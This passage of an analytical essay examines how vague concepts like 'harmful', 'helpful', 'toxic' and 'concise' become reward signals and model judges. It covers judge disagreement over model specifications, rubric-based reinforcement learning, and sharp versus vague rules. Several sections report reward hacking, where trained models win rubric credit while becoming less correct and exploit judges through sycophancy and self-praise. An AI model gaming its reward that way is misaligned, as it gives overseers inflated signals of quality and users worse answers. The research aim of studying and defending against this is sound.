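Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, checked how consistently such judges apply the same document. They wrote requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each given OpenAI's complete specification and judged the answers compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

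Claude flagged problems in 48% of 5,000 answers, o3 in 36% and Gemini in 37%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, but two judges flagging answers at random at these rates would agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained nothing false. Claude rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Both models had the same request, reply and specification, but they interpreted "factual" differently. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from differences in interpretation, not oversights.

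A compliance verdict also hides differences in quality. When a user in danger asked how to make a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to build a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others didn't, but the judges passed them all.

The difficult requests probably made agreement lower than it would be in everyday use. More recent results still show large differences. In *BMMS* (2026), three judges checked GPT-4o's replies to the same 40 test questions for violations of OpenAI's strictest rules. They found violations in 22.5%, 35% and 42.5% of the replies. In *SpecEval* (2025), a human annotator and a judge model agreed only about as often as chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.15, though this was only one pair.

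Judges agree much more on narrower questions. *PowerBench* (2026) studies how models respond to requests that would shift power between people, including how often they refuse. Its two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.78 in English and between 0.77 and 0.80 in seven other languages. Language models can therefore judge consistently, and much of the disagreement over specifications probably comes from the wording of the rules.

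A rule can also lose important information before a judge uses it to assess a reply. *BMMS* describes software that turned specifications into separate test rules. One prohibition lost the clause that exempted cases in which obeying it would enable a worse harm. The judge could have understood this exemption but never received it, so it counted some permitted replies as violations.

### Helpful answers and lists of criteria

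Many developers reward helpfulness with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the reply mentions a drug's side effects. A judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with GRPO on such rewards for medical and scientific questions. A panel of three stronger models checked the results.

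The analysis separates the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric, a distinction much like the one between detection errors and definition errors. When GPT-4o mini supplied the reward in the medical runs, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credit early in training and 65% near the end. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the wrongly credited criteria required two things, and the reply had supplied only one. The judge had to answer yes or no, so it couldn't give partial credit and gave full credit instead.

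A better judge couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. After medical training with the better judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

The weights of the criteria may explain this result. Criteria that reward including something carried 90% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify a fact or penalise unwanted content carried 9%. Training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 28% to 43% in the first group and slightly lowered it in the second. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with different weights, so the imbalance is a plausible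 but unproven cause. The panel also consisted of models, although it agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

### Which mismatches appear

| Mismatch | "Toxic" | "Concise" | "Harmful" and "helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graded concept becomes pass or fail | Yes, wherever a cutoff is applied | No, if the penalty grows with length | Yes for compliance; partly for rubrics, which add up many verdicts |
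| A relative standard becomes a fixed number | Partly, with one cutoff for different settings | Yes, though GRPO reduces the effect | Not clearly, since judges read the request |
| Distinct words share one test | Yes, for toxicity, hate speech and incivility | Yes, for "short" and "concise" | Not tested directly |
| The instrument drops information | Yes: speaker, target and conversation | Yes: whether the words are needed | Yes: lost exemptions and unlisted faults |
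| Disagreement becomes one verdict | Yes, among people | Not tested directly | Yes, among model judges |

Missing information is the only mismatch that clearly appears in all three cases, so a developer who turns a new word into a reward should first list the information people use to judge it and check which of it the instrument receives. The fixed number is the clearest problem for "concise", as the theory of gradable adjectives predicts. Loss of gradation is the easiest mismatch to avoid, because a designer can keep a continuous score or add up many criteria.

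### Where the comparison breaks down

The evidence from spatial words might still be a poor guide to "harmful". People's use of "near" depends on a few factors that researchers can vary separately, such as distance, size and rival objects. In bare scenes, distance alone predicts most of the ratings. But a reply can be harmful because it is dangerous, deceptive, insulting or unfair to someone outside the conversation, and these harms can't be measured in a common unit.

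Even comparisons can be vague when a word has many dimensions, as D'Ambrosio and Hedden show with "healthy". If Bill has better muscles and joints than Suzy but a weaker heart, whether she is healthier depends on how much each of these counts, and several ways of combining them may be reasonable.

The same applies to "helpful". Suppose answer A scores 6 for completeness and 3 for correctness, while answer B scores 4 and 5. If completeness has 70% of the weight, A wins by 5.1 to 4.3. If correctness has 70%, B wins by 4.7 to 3.9. When the question is which of two cups is closer to a plate, comparing outputs avoids the need to choose a threshold, but it doesn't avoid the need to choose weights. Training on pairs of replies or ranking them within a GRPO group therefore can't remove this kind of vagueness.

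Choosing the weights is also a moral question. If nearly all speakers accept "near" for a picture, that mostly settles whether the word applies. But if most raters accept a reply that mocks a minority, the minority may still have a good objection, and a reward fitted to average ratings would follow the majority anyway. For "harmful", a developer therefore has to decide whose judgements count and defend that decision, because measurement can't determine whose should.

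Learned judges also fail in ways that a distance rule can't. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy and self-praise among the ways models exploit them. A model can raise its score by saying that its reply is thorough, which would have no effect on a reward based on the distance between two boxes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make such exploits harder by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. This may stop a model from relying on a fixed template, but it can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

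These objections suggest additional mismatches for "harmful" and give no reason to expect fewer than for "near". They also weaken the case for copying the remedies. A survey and a fitted formula may be enough for "next to", but a reward for harmlessness also needs an explicit choice of values and protection against replies that influence the judge.

### When a sharp rule is better

Replacing a vague word with a precise test can also help. A US federal statute raises the maximum penalty for drug sales within 1,000 feet of a school, rather than "near a school", which courts would have to interpret. The distance is arbitrary, and the rule can cover a house 990 feet away across a river and miss one 1,010 feet away on the same street. But anyone can measure the distance in advance, and two courts with the same map should reach the same answer.

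Developers sometimes need that kind of predictability. Jigsaw retrained Perspective, its toxicity classifier, without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when other researchers rescored a large benchmark with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The ranking of 37 language models also changed. A published formula for the distance between the centres of two boxes will still give the same result in ten years if researchers also keep the boxes.

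A strict rule can still be vague. The three judges in *BMMS* differed by 20 percentage points on rules that OpenAI had written as hard constraints, because the wording still left room for interpretation. A 100-word limit leaves almost nothing to interpret, so it works well when a reply has to fit on a small screen, even though it is a poor definition of "concise".

The exact boundary of a sharp rule usually matters more in training than in law. Most people near a school have no interest in selling drugs, so where the law draws the line around the school rarely affects them. Training adjusts a generator only to increase its reward, so its outputs will shift towards whatever passes most reliably. Prosecutors can also decline an absurd case, whereas a reward program applies its rule to every output.

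A sharp rule is therefore most useful when the developer cares about the measured quantity itself, or when mistakes near the cutoff do little harm compared with the benefit of a predictable answer. It also helps to name the rule after what it measures. The statute specifies 1,000 feet, which doesn't imply that a house at 1,010 feet isn't near the school. A benchmark could likewise report how many pictures have "centres within 200 pixels" without presenting that as the number that show a cup next to a plate.
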